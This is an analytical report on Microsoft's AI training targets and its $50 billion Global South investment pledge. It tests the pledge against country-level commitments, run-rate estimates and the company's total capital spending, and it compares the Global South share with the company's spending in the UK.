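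Microsoft can meet its new target for India, 20 million people trained by 2030, at a slower pace than in 2025. It doubled the target after training 5.6 million people in about eleven months. If those people count toward the 20 million, as the word "doubling" implies, 14.4 million remain. Microsoft would then need to train about 2.9 million a year from 2026 to 2030, about half its 2025 pace. If they don't count, it would need to train 4 million a year.

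When Microsoft (2026) launched Elevate for Educators in India, it stated that the program's two million teachers are part of the 20 million target, so adding them to that figure would count them twice. It is less clear whether the eight million students who are supposed to benefit will also count toward the target.

Microsoft's target for South Africa looks much harder to meet. The company had two years, ending no later than the end of 2026, to reach one million people. That is 500,000 a year, more than three times the number it trained in 2024.

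In the UAE, Microsoft described programs for more than 250,000 students, teachers and other education staff and more than 55,000 government employees. Together they would cover about 31% of the target if everyone finished. Most of this training was still to come in November 2025, including a program with the government to train 30,000 educators and 70,000 students over the following year. By then, Microsoft had trained 1,200 senior government leaders with the business school INSEAD and local partners.

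### What counts as trained

The targets would mean more if Microsoft used one definition of training. It has promised to "skill" people, to "equip" them with skills and to help them earn credentials, and it specified no minimum course length or test for the 5.6 million people in India.

A training program can count people at several stages. Those it has "reached" may have only seen the material or signed up, and may never finish. A completed course is better evidence of training, and a credential gives the learner a certificate or badge to show employers. The certificate may reflect a short introductory course or a difficult technical exam.

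In fiscal year 2024, Microsoft reported 16 million registered learners and 9.7 million completed courses on its Community Training platform, which other organizations use to run their own courses. At most 61% of the registered learners had therefore finished a course, and the share was probably lower because one person can complete several.

Microsoft published a more detailed breakdown for South Africa. Of the 150,000 or more people it trained there in 2024, 95,000 were certified and 1,800 found work through its Skills for Jobs program. The 50,000 certification exams that Microsoft promised to fund would cover only 5% of the national target of one million people, so most of them will presumably receive lighter training.

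Microsoft said that its programs in India had led to jobs or "entrepreneurial opportunities" for more than 125,000 people, about 2% of those trained. The share in South Africa was about 1%. Many learners were probably still at school or already had jobs, so these low figures don't prove that the courses failed. But without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how many of those who found work would have done so anyway.

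From July 2020 to June 2024, Microsoft "trained and certified" 14.1 million people worldwide, or about 3.5 million a year. It then trained 5.6 million in India alone in less than a year. Demand for AI courses grew greatly in between, which could explain much of the increase. Microsoft may also be offering shorter courses, or counting people who finish a course without a certificate.

Elevate has a stricter target than most of the country programs because it requires a credential. In July 2025 Microsoft said it would help 20 million people worldwide earn a credential within two years, at levels "ranging from foundational fluency to advanced technical training". Smith and Crampton later gave the deadline as 2028, which may be a few months later than the original. The Indian target is also 20 million but is a separate goal, and an Indian learner who earns a credential could count toward both.

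Microsoft has also widened the meaning of "credential" since then. In October 2026 it released one that people can earn from their everyday work without taking a test, according to its *Introducing a credential based on real work*. Evidence from real work may be a better measure of skill than an exam. If Microsoft counts these credentials toward the Elevate target of 20 million, they could also make that target much easier to reach.

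## Whether the country pledges add up to $50 billion

Microsoft has not explained how it arrived at $50 billion, but its published figures allow two inferences. The $50 billion could be the sum of its country pledges, or it could be a run rate, meaning one year's spending projected forward at the same level. The pledges total about $44 billion as announced, but only about $32 billion of that is due from January 2026 onward. The run rate comes to $50 billion over five years and is the more likely explanation.

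### The headline sum

The headline total adds the pledges as Microsoft announced them, without adjusting for differences in their dates or in what they cover. The table leaves out Kenya because Microsoft never promised an amount of its own there, and Thailand because its pledge came six weeks after the $50 billion statement.

| Country | Pledge, $ billion | Period |
|---|---|---|
| India | 20.5 | January 2025 to December 2029 |
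| UAE | 15.2 | 2023 to 2029 |
| Brazil | 2.7 | September 2024 to September 2027 |
| Malaysia | 2.2 | May 2024 to May 2028 |
| Indonesia | 1.7 | April 2024 to April 2028 |
| Mexico | 1.3 | September 2024 to September 2027 |
| South Africa | 0.3 | March 2025 to December 2027 |
| **Total** | **43.9** | |

India and the UAE make up 81% of the total, so the result depends mostly on how those two are counted.

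Microsoft's country pledges add up to $43.9 billion, but some of that money is probably too old to count toward the $50 billion. The sum includes $7.3 billion for the UAE from 2023 to 2025, part of which is the $1.5 billion for G42 shares, an example of the older money. The sum's closeness to $50 billion is therefore weaker evidence that Microsoft added up its pledges and rounded.

Even a much looser count reaches only $47.6 billion. It adds the $1 billion Kenyan package, Mexico's $1.1 billion plan from 2020, the roughly $1.1 billion that Microsoft had already invested in South Africa and the $500 million reported for Chile. The South African figure is not double-counted, because Microsoft described the 5.4 billion rand as "additional". But this count goes back six years and includes a Kenyan project that G42 was supposed to finance.

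TMTPost reported that the "more than $10 billion" Microsoft announced for the Gulf in September 2026 includes the $7.9 billion for the UAE. Adding the full Gulf figure to the other pledges therefore probably counts that $7.9 billion twice, and the resulting total of $53.9 billion doesn't show that the pledges now cover the whole program.

### Money due from January 2026

Readers told in February 2026 that Microsoft will reach $50 billion by the end of the decade will probably assume that most of the money is still to come. To test that assumption, the next table counts only the part of each pledge due from January 2026.

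Microsoft has not published yearly amounts for most of the pledges, so the calculation spreads each one evenly over its period. The Brazil pledge, for example, covers 36 months from October 2024 to September 2027. Of those months, 21 fall after 2025, so the calculation assigns 21/36 of the $2.7 billion, or $1.58 billion, to that part of the period. The announcements for India and the UAE list the money for 2026 to 2029 separately.

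| Pledge | Amount, $ billion | Months from January 2026 | Due from January 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, announced January 2025 | 3.0 | 12 of 24 | 1.50 |
| India, announced December 2025 | 17.5 | all 48 | 17.50 |
| UAE, 2026 to 2029 | 7.9 | all 48 | 7.90 |
| Brazil | 2.7 | 21 of 36 | 1.58 |
| Malaysia | 2.2 | 28 of 48 | 1.28 |
| Indonesia | 1.7 | 28 of 48 | 0.99 |
| Mexico | 1.3 | 21 of 36 | 0.76 |
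| South Africa | 0.3 | 24 of 34 | 0.21 |
| **Total** | | | **31.72** |

On this count, pledges cover about $31.7 billion of the $50 billion and leave $18.3 billion without a published pledge behind it.

The pledges fall short of $50 billion even if Microsoft didn't spend the money evenly. The two largest, $25.4 billion in all, start in January 2026, so the assumption of even spending doesn't affect them. The other six total $11.2 billion. If Microsoft had spent none of that by the end of 2025, the count would rise to $36.6 billion, leaving a gap of $13.4 billion. If it had spent all of it, the gap would be $24.6 billion. Neither extreme is realistic, because by then Microsoft had opened cloud regions in Indonesia and Malaysia but still had building to do in Johor.

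The gap narrows further if the count begins earlier, in July 2024, the start of fiscal year 2025. All $24.8 billion for India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa then qualifies. Malaysia and Indonesia contribute $3.7 billion, since only two months of each pledge fall before that date. The UAE contributes $10.8 billion, which is its $7.9 billion plus half of the $5.8 billion that Microsoft spent there on data centers and running costs from 2023 to 2025. The total is $39.3 billion, still $10.7 billion short.

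### Operating costs in the pledges

The gap widens if the $50 billion excludes ordinary running costs. Smith and Crampton mentioned data center infrastructure and programs for schools, nonprofits and skills, but not operating expenses or cost of goods sold, which make up $2.4 billion of the UAE's $7.9 billion. The larger Indian pledge also covers "ongoing operations", but Microsoft has not published an amount for them.

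Running costs make up 30% of the UAE pledge. Removing the same share from both the India and UAE pledges leaves $12.2 billion for India and $5.5 billion for the UAE. If the other pledges are counted in full, the total from January 2026 falls from $31.7 billion to about $24.1 billion. Published pledges would then cover less than half of the $50 billion.

The true share in India may well be higher, which would lower the total further. But Microsoft may also count running costs toward the $50 billion without saying so. It openly counted them for the UAE, and Geo News reported that Smith told Reuters the Gulf plan covers "the expansion of operations in the region" as well as infrastructure.

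### The UAE and the wider Gulf

The UAE pledge is the one most likely to be excluded, because the UAE is rich and has the world's highest rate of AI use. Without it, the headline sum drops to $28.7 billion and the count from January 2026 drops to $23.8 billion. Including the September 2026 plan for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait would raise the count.

| What the count from January 2026 includes | Total, $ billion | Short of $50 billion by |
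|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 31.7 | 18.3 |
| All except the UAE | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| Gulf plan in place of the UAE's $7.9 billion | 33.8 | 16.2 |
| Gulf plan on top of the UAE's $7.9 billion | 41.7 | 8.3 |

The Gulf plan most likely includes the UAE money, so $33.8 billion is the better figure for late 2026. Adding the roughly $1.4 billion due in the UAE before September would raise it to $35.2 billion, and leaving out any Gulf spending planned for 2030 would lower it.

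Thailand's pledge would add $1 billion to each row. No combination reaches $50 billion, even the one that probably includes the Emirati money twice.

### The run rate

Microsoft reported more than $8 billion for data centers and more than $2 billion for programs in fiscal year 2025. At a run rate of $10 billion a year, the total would reach $50 billion in five years.

The weak point is the choice of which five years to count, because the February post has no start date. The table compares four possible five-year periods with December 2029, which Microsoft used as the end of the decade in its UAE announcement. The last column shows how much Microsoft would have spent by 18 February 2026 at an even $10 billion a year.

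| Five-year period | Fit with an end date of December 2029 | Spent before the announcement, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2029 | Six months early | 16.4 |
| January 2025 to December 2029 | Exact | 11.3 |
| July 2025 to June 2030 | Six months late | 6.4 |
| January 2026 to December 2030 | One year late | 1.3 |

The calendar years 2025 to 2029 match the UAE date exactly, but the $10 billion comes from a fiscal year that began six months before that period. The two fiscal-year periods match Microsoft's accounts better. The last period is the most natural for a new promise made in early 2026. It fits the common phrase "by 2030" but conflicts with Microsoft's use of "the end of this decade".

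When Microsoft announced $15.2 billion for the UAE in November 2025, it included money already spent since 2023. Counting the $50 billion from 2024 or 2025 would therefore be consistent with its earlier practice.

If the count covers only the four calendar years from 2026 to 2029, spending a flat $10 billion a year would total $40 billion. Microsoft would need modest growth to reach $50 billion. If spending grew 8% a year from the fiscal 2025 level, it would be about $11.2 billion in 2026, $12.1 billion in 2027, $13.1 billion in 2028 and $14.1 billion in 2029, for a total of just over $50 billion. "On pace" could equally describe flat spending or a gradual rise like this.

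India alone could supply that growth. Spread evenly, Microsoft's January 2025 pledge there came to $1.5 billion a year, a rate that would total $6 billion over four years. The two pledges together provide $19 billion for 2026 to 2029. Replacing the $6 billion with $19 billion and holding everything else at the fiscal 2025 level raises the four-year total from $40 billion to $53 billion. If the Indian pledge includes $4.4 billion to $8.8 billion of payroll, the illustrative range used earlier, the total without it is about $44 billion to $49 billion.

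### Why the run rate fits better

The run rate is preferable largely because it uses the only annual amounts in the February post and because "on pace" normally describes a rate of spending. It also includes the $2 billion a year for schools, nonprofits and skills, most of which is not in the country pledges. Adding up the pledges would require a list of countries, which Microsoft did not publish.

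*Microsoft to invest 50 bn on AI infra in Global South* (Deccan Herald, 2026) reports that the $50 billion includes the Indian pledge. This is the best evidence that Microsoft added up its pledges to get the total, but it fits either explanation, because money spent in India counts toward the company's annual spending in the Global South regardless of how it reached the total.

Fiscal year 2025 offers a further test, because Microsoft published a total for it. With even spending, these parts of the pledges fell in that year:

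- $1.5 billion for the UAE, counting capital expenditure only
- $750 million for India
- $680 million for Brazil
- $550 million for Malaysia
- $430 million for Indonesia
- $330 million for Mexico
- about $30 million for South Africa.

At an even pace of spending, the country pledges add up to about $4.3 billion for the year, or about $4.7 billion with Microsoft's older plans for Mexico and South Africa. The company reported spending more than $8 billion on infrastructure that year, so the pledges account for only a little over half. Either Microsoft spent faster than an even pace in the countries with pledges, or it spent several billion dollars on countries and projects without them. Either way, adding up the pledges would have given a poor estimate of the total.

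The run-rate explanation also has problems. Smith and Crampton wrote that the $50 billion "is based on" the five-part program, not on the previous year's spending. They also wrote that Microsoft had "steadily increased" its infrastructure investment, so a forecast of flat spending for five years would have been cautious. Microsoft surely has internal budgets for the coming years. Those budgets could have produced a total near $50 billion, and Smith and Crampton could have added the fiscal 2025 amounts to the post as examples.

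The run rate's match with $50 billion isn't proof either, because the figures behind it are round numbers. "More than $8 billion" and "more than $2 billion" could mean $8.4 billion and $2.3 billion, which would total $53.5 billion over five years. The run rate still requires fewer assumptions than a sum of pledges, which reaches $50 billion only by including spending that Microsoft never announced by country.

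### What could fill the gap

Programs for schools, nonprofits and skills would cover a large part of the $18.3 billion gap, so the gap does not mean that Microsoft is likely to miss its $50 billion figure. At $2 billion a year, these programs would add $8 billion from 2026 to 2029, although some of the training may already be in the country pledges.

Microsoft will also keep spending in countries after their pledges expire. Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia and Mexico together receive about $2.3 billion a year under the 2024 pledges. At that rate they would receive $9.2 billion over four years, but the pledges cover only $4.6 billion of that. The next table combines these estimates with spending Microsoft announced after February 2026, assuming that the Gulf plan includes the UAE money and ends in 2029.

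| Possible spending, 2026 to 2029 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Programs for schools, nonprofits and skills | 8.0 |
| Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia and Mexico after their pledges expire | 4.6 |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and additions in the UAE | 2.1 |
| Thailand, including 2029 at the same rate | 1.3 |
| South Africa in 2028 and 2029 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **16.2** |

This leaves about $2.1 billion, or roughly $500 million a year, for everything else. That could include spending in Chile and on internet access, work on African and Asian languages, and measuring AI use. It would also include any expansions beyond what Microsoft has pledged, which seem likely in Johor and perhaps in Indonesia.

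A list of pledges can also leave out large projects. A total calculated in February would have included nothing for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, although Microsoft had built or planned cloud regions in all three.

The estimates in the table are rough, and their closeness to $18.3 billion is partly luck. The remainder grows if programs cost Microsoft less than the reported $2 billion a year, or if the company lets spending in Brazil fall after 2027. Still, continuing existing work would cover most of the gap without any major new country pledge.

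### How much was new in February 2026

Microsoft had already announced most of the $50 billion if the UAE is included. Existing pledges covered 63% of the total if the count starts in January 2026, or 48% without the UAE. The share rises to 79% if the count starts in July 2024.

In the first case, at most the remaining 37%, or $18.3 billion, could have been new to the public. About $8 billion of that would be for school, nonprofit and skills programs that Microsoft was already running. That leaves roughly $10.3 billion for other spending that no country pledge covered. Microsoft did not assign any of this money to a country or project in February, and much of it may already have been in its internal plans.

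Microsoft may have already planned to spend all of the $50 billion. A run rate assumes that a company continues as before, so it requires no new decision to spend. In February, Microsoft announced how large the program could become, but it did not say that it had raised any budget to reach that size.

Microsoft announced its $17.5 billion pledge to India in December 2025, almost certainly counted it toward the $50 billion in February 2026, and included it again in the $20.5 billion that Rediff and Prokerala reported in August and September.

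### What Microsoft has said since

Microsoft does not appear to have revised the $50 billion or broken it down by country since February 2026. Microsoft's list of Smith's later blog posts includes pieces on cloud competition in Britain, AI adoption in the United States, and jobs for the next generation, but none of those titles refers to the Global South total. Crampton has continued to make the argument behind the $50 billion, warning, according to Cloud Wars, that the digital divide must not become an even greater AI divide.

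The closest thing to an update is the Gulf announcement in September, when Smith spoke of adding to Microsoft's earlier plans on "an aggressive spending schedule". If the $50 billion includes the Gulf, the additions should either raise the total or replace spending elsewhere. Smith did not say which, or how much of the $10 billion was an addition.

The new money may be too little to change a figure as round as $50 billion. If Microsoft had already planned half of the $2.1 billion left after the UAE pledge, the new money would be about $1 billion, or 2% of the $50 billion. If the $10 billion is separate from the UAE pledge, the new money would be much more, and it would be harder to explain why the $50 billion figure didn't change.

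Fiscal year 2026 is over, so Microsoft could publish what it spent that year on data centers and programs in the Global South, which would be more useful than another headline total. A combined figure near $10 billion would support the assumption that spending is the same each year, while $13 billion or more would suggest that $50 billion is too low for a five-year period. A breakdown by country would also show how much of the spending comes from the published pledges and whether Microsoft counts the UAE.

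## How $50 billion compares with Microsoft's total capital spending

In fiscal year 2025, Microsoft spent $8 billion on data centers serving the Global South, or about 9% of its capital expenditure. Its total spending has since grown so fast that the same amount would be less than 5% of what it plans to spend in calendar year 2026. That is a small share for countries with most of the world's people, although India's share of the spending seems to be at least as large as its share of Microsoft's sales.

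### Microsoft's capex since 2024

Microsoft's capital spending, including finance leases, was $88.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, the sum of the figures in its four quarterly reports. It rose 65% to $145.3 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment were lower, at $64.6 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $115.9 billion in fiscal year 2026. Most of the difference comes from finance leases, which Microsoft counts in full when they begin but pays for over many years.

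Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion from July to September 2026, the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. The company had forecast more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the $45.2 billion reflected late deliveries of capacity by other companies. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that she expected capital spending of more than $50 billion from October to December and about $170 billion for calendar 2026.

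The $170 billion covers the second half of fiscal year 2026 and the first half of fiscal year 2027, so adding it to either year's total would count six months twice.

Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 twice. The original forecast was $190 billion, including about $25 billion from higher component prices (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). In July, the company cut it to about $175 billion because of an accounting change (Microsoft, 2026). In October, it cut the forecast to $170 billion because of the late deliveries (李, 2026, *微软电话会*), and some of that spending will move into 2027.

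In the accounting change, Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. A lease that covers most of a building's useful life normally counts as a finance lease. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so under the new estimate it can become an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the actual investment stays the same. If the change still accounts for $15 billion, the 2026 plan would be about $185 billion under the old 15-year estimate.

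Hood has not given a total for fiscal year 2027, but she expects capital spending to exceed the previous year's. In October, Microsoft said growth would speed up in the second half of the fiscal year because of spending on processors, more expensive memory and storage, and the delayed capacity. If it spends $50 billion in each of the three quarters from October 2026, the total for fiscal year 2027 will be about $195 billion.

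### The Global South share

Dividing the $8 billion by the $88.2 billion gives the fairest comparison, because both figures cover the same fiscal year. The table also shows what would happen if Microsoft kept spending $8 billion a year on data centers for the Global South.

| Period | Total capex, $ billion | Share at a steady $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 88.2 | 9.1% |
| Fiscal year 2026 | 145.3 | 5.5% |
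| Calendar year 2026, company forecast | about 170 | 4.7% |
| Fiscal year 2027, at $50 billion in each remaining quarter | about 195 | 4.1% |

Only the 9.1% figure uses actual spending for both amounts. It is approximate because Microsoft said "more than" $8 billion and did not say whether that amount includes finance leases. If it excludes them, the better comparison is with the $64.6 billion in cash spending, which gives 12%.

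Microsoft has probably raised its spending in the Global South, which would make the later percentages lower limits. To keep the share at 9.1%, it would have needed to spend about $13.2 billion on data centers there in fiscal year 2026, and would need to spend about $15.4 billion in calendar 2026. Spending in India could account for part of the increase. Microsoft's two pledges to India provide about $3.3 billion a year more from 2026 to 2029 than the first pledge did in 2025. Adding that to the $8 billion gives $11.3 billion, or 6.6% of the calendar 2026 total. This figure counts salaries and training in India as data center spending.

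Other countries would have to add about $4 billion a year to close the remaining gap. The published pledges don't suggest an increase that large. Planned spending in the UAE is nearly flat, and the South African pledge is smaller than what came before it. The share has therefore probably fallen since fiscal year 2025, although Microsoft may be building more in the Global South than it was then.

Higher component prices also reduce what a flat budget buys. They account for $25 billion of the original $190 billion forecast, an increase of about 15% over the $165 billion the same purchases would otherwise have cost. If prices rise as much in the Global South, $8 billion buys about 13% less than before.

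### Why $50 billion should not be divided by one year's capex

The $50 billion covers several years, probably about five if it is a run rate, so it has to be compared with capital spending over the same number of years. Dividing it by the $145.3 billion for fiscal year 2026 alone gives 34%, which overstates the Global South's share of Microsoft's capital spending.

The $50 billion also includes about $2 billion a year for schools, nonprofits and training, most of which is not capex. Adding it to the fiscal 2025 data center spending would raise the share from 9% to 11% without adding any buildings or chips. A comparison that included these programs would also have to add Microsoft's worldwide spending on similar programs, valued the same way, to the total.

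Without the programs, five years of Global South spending at the fiscal 2025 rate would come to $40 billion. If those years are fiscal 2025 to 2029 and Microsoft's capex is $170 billion in each of the last three, its five-year total would be about $744 billion, and the Global South's share would be 5.4%. If capex is $195 billion in each of those three years, the share would be 4.9%.

As a measure of scale, $50 billion is roughly what Microsoft expects to spend on capex worldwide from October to December 2026.

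### Smith's January 2025 figures

Smith wrote separately in Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (3 January 2025) that the company was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centers in fiscal year 2025, more than half of it in the United States. Techzine's *Microsoft commits 80 billion to build AI datacenters* observed that much of the work was already done, since the fiscal year was half over.

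The $80 billion is a forecast, but like the $8 billion, it covers only data centers. The Global South's share of it was 10%, close to its 9% share of total capital spending.

If more than half of the $80 billion in Smith's estimate was for the United States, less than $40 billion remained for all other countries combined. If all of the Global South's $8 billion went to data centers, it made up at least a fifth of that non-US spending. The Global South's share of the total is low largely because Microsoft spends so much in the US.

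In the same post, Smith wrote that Microsoft had announced plans in 2024 to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years. He did not list the countries. The 2024 pledges to Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Brazil total $7.9 billion, or about 23% of the $35 billion, though two of the pledges run for four years and some of the money is for training. India's first pledge came four days after the post, so it was probably not included in the $35 billion.

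The $35 billion includes richer countries, so it is not an earlier version of the $50 billion. It also excludes some of the money that Smith hoped to attract. He mentioned an international fund with the investment firms BlackRock and MGX that could add as much as $100 billion for AI infrastructure and its suppliers. Most of that would presumably come from other investors.

### The pledge to the United Kingdom

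In September 2025 Microsoft announced a $30 billion investment in the United Kingdom from 2025 through 2028. Half of that, $15 billion, is capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure. The other half pays for training and operations, including a workforce of 6,000 in research, game development, sales and other work.

Microsoft's capital spending in the UK, which has less than 1% of the world's people, averages $3.75 billion a year. That is 47% of what the company spent on data centers for the whole Global South in fiscal year 2025.

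The table compares the UK with the two largest pledges in the Global South program, using populations of about 70 million for the UK, 11 million for the UAE and 1.46 billion for India. Microsoft has not published how much of the Indian pledge is capital spending, so the range for India assumes a share between 50%, as in the UK, and 70%, as in the UAE.

| Country | Period | Whole pledge, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Capex per person over four years |
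|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2025 to 2028 | 30.0 | 15.0 | about $215 |
| UAE | 2026 to 2029 | 7.9 | 5.5 | about $500 |
| India | 2026 to 2029 | 17.5 | 8.8 to 12.2 | $6 to $8 |

Per person, the UK gets roughly 25 to 36 times as much capital spending as India. The UAE gets more than twice as much as the UK, so if the $8 billion includes data centers there, the average for the rest of the Global South is even lower than it appears from the headline figures.

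The British pledge also shows that plans for rich countries can be uncertain. It included the country's largest supercomputer, which Microsoft was to build at Loughton in Essex with Nscale, a British data center company. Nscale owned the project, and Microsoft was to be the main tenant. The site was due to open in early 2027 with 50 megawatts of computing and 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 because the site was not expected to get grid power until the 2030s.

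Microsoft said the decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to working with Nscale. It did not say it was reducing the $30 billion, and it could spend the money elsewhere in the UK. Nscale is looking for other sources of power for Loughton.

### Whether the share is too small

The argument that the share is small is based on population. If four-fifths of the world's 8.2 billion people live in the Global South, the $8 billion comes to about $1.20 per person there. The other $80 billion of fiscal 2025 capital spending comes to almost $50 per person in the Global North, about 40 times as much.

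A smaller share of people use AI in the South than in the North, but this explains only part of the difference in capex. If four-fifths of working-age people also live in the South, then at the usage rates for the second quarter of 2026, about 69% of AI users live there. Capex per user would still be more than 20 times as high in the North.

One main reply to this argument is that Microsoft has to build where it finds paying customers and electricity. The other is that a data center in one country can serve people in another, so the location of the spending matters less than it seems.

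#### Paying customers

The number of users is a poor measure of demand for data centers, because someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week needs far less computing than a company that runs AI agents all day or trains its own models. Herrera reported that Anthropic, the American AI company, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing from November 2026 to May 2033. That averages about $6.8 billion a year, not far below the $8 billion that Microsoft spent on data centers for the entire Global South, though the first figure is revenue for Microsoft and the second is investment.

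Anthropic must pay regardless of how much computing it uses. Microsoft and G42 reportedly wanted a similar promise from Kenya, which could not guarantee as much as they wanted. A customer that can commit money years in advance can get a data center built, while a ministry or small business with the same need but less money may not.

Sales in India also support the argument that Microsoft's spending follows paying customers. Its main Indian sales company had revenue of about $3.3 billion in the year to March 2025, roughly 1.2% of Microsoft's worldwide revenue for fiscal year 2025. Spread evenly over the pledge period, the capex part of the larger Indian pledge would be between 1.3% and 1.8% of Microsoft's 2026 capex, slightly more than India's share of sales. This is only one country, and the Indian company's accounts could understate Microsoft's sales there because it may bill some Indian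 customers through other companies.

But Microsoft can't just follow demand at the moment, because it has more than it can serve, as Hood said in both July and October. When computing is scarce, it has to choose which customers and regions to supply first, so low spending in a country does not prove that people there want little computing. Roughly two-thirds of capital spending in the April to June quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Hood said Microsoft can buy these relatively late and slow its purchases if demand changes, which should also give it some freedom over where to install them.

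In January 2025, Smith argued that the United States and China were competing to spread their AI to other countries and that the "fastest first mover" would probably win. He wrote that a country that standardizes on one AI platform is likely to keep using it, as many developing countries did with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. If he is right, Microsoft has a reason to build in the Global South before demand arrives, and shouldn't base the size of its investment on present sales alone.

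#### Electricity

Power supply affects where Microsoft builds. The company wrote that its ability to invest so much in the UK depended "in no small measure" on the government's work to reform planning, expand electricity capacity and create stable regulation. Microsoft left Loughton when the power supply for the site fell years behind schedule.

Microsoft added about a gigawatt of data center capacity worldwide in the April to June quarter of 2026. The full plan for Olkaria called for the same amount, which was far more than Kenya's existing grid could supply. Many poorer countries could not quickly supply the electricity for even a small part of that growth.

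Electricity shortages better explain why a particular site stalled than why the Global South as a whole receives 9% of the money. Shortages also stop projects in rich countries, as at Loughton, near London. The Kenyan talks seem to have failed more directly over payments, and in India Microsoft has already secured large renewable power agreements.

A better test would compare the places where Microsoft has both customers and available power. The company reported opening 88 data centers in fiscal year 2026, including 31 on five continents in the last quarter, but it did not break those figures down by country. The figures therefore don't show how often a lack of power ruled out a site that Microsoft otherwise wanted.

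#### Data centers in other countries

Distance is not a serious obstacle for most uses of AI. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Nairobi is roughly 3,500 kilometers from the UAE, so a signal could make the round trip in about 35 milliseconds on a direct cable. Real routes are longer and add other delays, but a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer, so few users would notice the delay.

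Capacity in rich countries therefore benefits the Global South to some extent, but Microsoft has not published how much. For example, if 5% of the other $80 billion of fiscal 2025 capital spending served users in the South, that would add $4 billion and raise the South's share from 9% to almost 14%.

The $8 billion may already include some of this remote capacity, because the word "serving" is ambiguous. If so, adding remote capacity would count it twice, and the share spent inside the Global South would be below 9%.

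Remote service also works less well for some customers. Governments and banks may have to keep sensitive data under local control or in their own country, which rules out a data center abroad. Nadella said in July that control over AI was "increasingly top of mind" for customers, and Smith and Crampton described national control over data and systems as one of the needs their program must meet. Users of a distant data center also lose access if the connecting cables fail.

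Because computing is scarce, a Kenyan company that relies on servers in the UAE or Europe has to compete for them with customers there, who may be able to pay more. Local data centers can also sell to foreign customers, but a government can make local access a condition of providing them with land or power, which it cannot do for one abroad.
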